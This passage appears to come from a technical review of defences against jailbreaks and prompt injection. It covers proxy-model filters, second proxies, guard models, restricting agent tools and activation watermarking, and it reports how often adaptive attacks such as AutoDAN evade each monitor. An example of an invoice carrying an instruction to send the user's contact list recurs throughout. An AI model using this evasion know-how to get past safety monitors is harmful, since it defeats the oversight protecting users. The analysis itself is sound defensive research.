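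This is a worst-case result, and it gives no detection rate for ordinary attacks. It shows that such models can exist but doesn't show that any commercial model is one of them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived. Most jailbreaks and injections are readable without a long computation. For example, a small model can read the invoice's instruction to send the contact list. A filter could catch 99% of attacks like this without contradicting the theorem, but its developer couldn't guarantee that it would catch every attack on every possible model.

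Ball and colleagues also prove results for filters with much more computing time, but only when the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Their theorems support the claim that filters outside a model cannot guarantee its safety in general. This is narrower than their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. The theorems also don't prove that access to the model's internals would be enough.

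### Different vocabularies and secret proxies

Cai and colleagues argue that their draft-model safeguard is hard to attack adaptively because the draft model and the protected model have different vocabularies, and so divide text into different tokens. An attacker who uses gradients from both models to adjust a prompt would need tokens that both models recognise. The defender seems to lose little by choosing models with different vocabularies, since both draft models in the detection tests differed from the protected models in this way.

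However, different vocabularies hinder only attacks that work on tokens, and Cai and colleagues didn't test any adaptive attacks. Outsiders who lack a closed model's gradients can still revise the text and observe the replies, which doesn't require a common vocabulary. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text, so the vocabulary mismatch mainly hinders the weaker kind of attack. Some attackers may not need to adapt at all, because AutoDAN's attacks on Phi-3-medium hardly transferred to the small models.

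The defender could also keep the choice of proxy secret, so that an attacker wouldn't know which model to test against. But the number of suitable open models is limited. Choosing one of 32 at random provides five bits of secrecy, while a typical encryption key has at least 128. An attacker could test against several likely candidates, and an attack that evades one may also evade others.

Experiments on other defences suggest that secrecy gives limited protection. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that reads a model's hidden states. Attacks prepared without using any detector evaded the probe for 75% of harmful replies. When the attacker trained a separate probe and prepared attacks against it, the figure rose to 93%. Aremu and colleagues explain that any retrained probe finds much the same direction in the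 hidden states.

Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, which runs a model a second time with a hidden task in place of the user's request and raises an alarm if the model makes any of the same tool calls. Their attack on Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Secrecy helped, but most attacks succeeded despite it, so a defender who keeps the proxy secret should still measure how well the monitor works against an attacker who knows what the proxy is.

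### Adding a second proxy

A second proxy can catch attacks that the first one misses, but only if the two tend to miss different attacks. If the proxies miss shares m₁ and m₂ of successful attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

Suppose each proxy misses 20% of attacks. Of 1,000 successful attacks, the first proxy misses 200, and the second reduces that number as follows.

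| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Extra attacks caught by the second proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 40 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

The second proxy also adds false alarms. Suppose each proxy flags 2% of harmless requests, their false alarms are independent, and the application blocks a request if either proxy flags it. The false-positive rate is then nearly 4%. Among 100,000 requests that include 100 successful attacks, the second proxy would add about 1,960 false alarms. It would catch four more attacks if its misses had a correlation of 0.75 with the first proxy's, or 16 more if their misses were independent.

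Correlation between the proxies' misses also affects how long an adaptive attacker has to search. If the attacker has copies of the proxies and tries successful attacks at random, it takes an average of five attempts to find one that a single proxy misses. Adding a second proxy raises the average to 25 if their misses are independent, but only to about six if their misses have a correlation of 0.75. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

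Since related models tend to make the same errors, a defender might choose a second proxy from a different developer, or one that uses a different signal. But a proxy that differs greatly from the first may also differ greatly from the protected model, and so detect fewer of the attacks that work on that model. The defender can check this by running both proxies on attacks known to have succeeded and counting how many only the second one detects.

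### Checking replies and actions

An output filter can catch attacks that don't transfer to the proxy, but it may not recognise that a reply is harmful. Aremu and colleagues tested two guard models on harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Depending on the kind of attack, Llama Guard 3 missed 64% to 90% of the harmful replies and Qwen3Guard missed 39% to 88%, even though none of the attacks had been adapted to the guards. Other models had labelled the replies as harmful, so some of the misses may reflect labelling errors.

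For agents, the application can restrict actions without trying to recognise attacks. If the user asks only for a summary of the day's mail, the application can disable the tool that sends messages. The agent then can't send the contact list to anyone, even if the instruction in the invoice takes over both models. When a task does require sending mail, the application can ask the user to confirm any new recipient. These rules don't prevent a misleading summary or help against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the text itself.

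### A monitor with a secret key

Aremu and colleagues' activation watermarking uses a secret much harder to guess than the name of a proxy. The provider uses a secret key to generate a random direction w in the model's hidden states. The provider then fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states point towards w during harmful replies and away from w during harmless ones. The training also penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions.

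To check a reply, the monitor computes the cosine similarity cₜ between w and the hidden state of each token t. It then takes a weighted average:

T = Σ vₜcₜ / Σ vₜ

The weight vₜ rises steadily from the first token to the last, because harmful content usually becomes clearer as a reply goes on. If four tokens have similarities of −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then T is 0.9/2.5, or 0.36. The monitor flags the reply if T exceeds a threshold set using harmless replies. The full version adds up the similarities from several layers, each with its own direction.

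An attacker who knows the method but not the key can build a substitute detector with another key. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so learning to avoid one should help little in avoiding another. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each monitor missed under AutoDAN attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Attacks made without a detector | Attacks made against a substitute |
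|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe on hidden states | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The 37% is an average over pairs of different keys, and individual pairs ranged from 24% to 59%. Aremu and colleagues suggest that some replies produce only a weak signal under any key. They also looked for attacks that avoided four keyed detectors at once and found 16 in 1,000 (1.6%), close to the 1.9% expected if the misses were independent (0.37⁴). Six of those 16 also avoided a fifth detector. Different keys thus seem to provide the independence that ordinary proxies often lack, though 16 attacks is a small sample.

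The 37% probably understates the risk, because the attacks made without a detector did better. If the two columns are comparable, an attacker would use those attacks and evade the watermark 68% of the time. Judged by the best attack on each monitor, the watermark would still be the hardest in the table to evade, but by a much smaller margin than the last column suggests.

In another test, the attacker prepared attacks on a watermarked Mistral-7B with a different key. Without a monitor, 31.7% of the AutoDAN attacks produced a harmful reply from the original Qwen2.5-7B, while only 0.5% produced one undetected from the watermarked version. For attacks in several languages, the figure fell less, from 24.2% to 13.2%. Fine-tuning may also have changed how often the model complied, so detection may not explain the whole reduction.

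All these tests assume that the attacker can't query the real detector. A provider that silently flags replies for later review comes closer to meeting this condition than one that blocks them, because each block gives the attacker information. The watermark also lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, from 82.3% to 80.1%.

Only a provider can use the method on a closed model, because it requires fine-tuning the model and reading its hidden states. A customer could watermark an open proxy instead, but the signal would appear only when the proxy itself wrote a harmful reply. An attack that affected only the closed model would go undetected.
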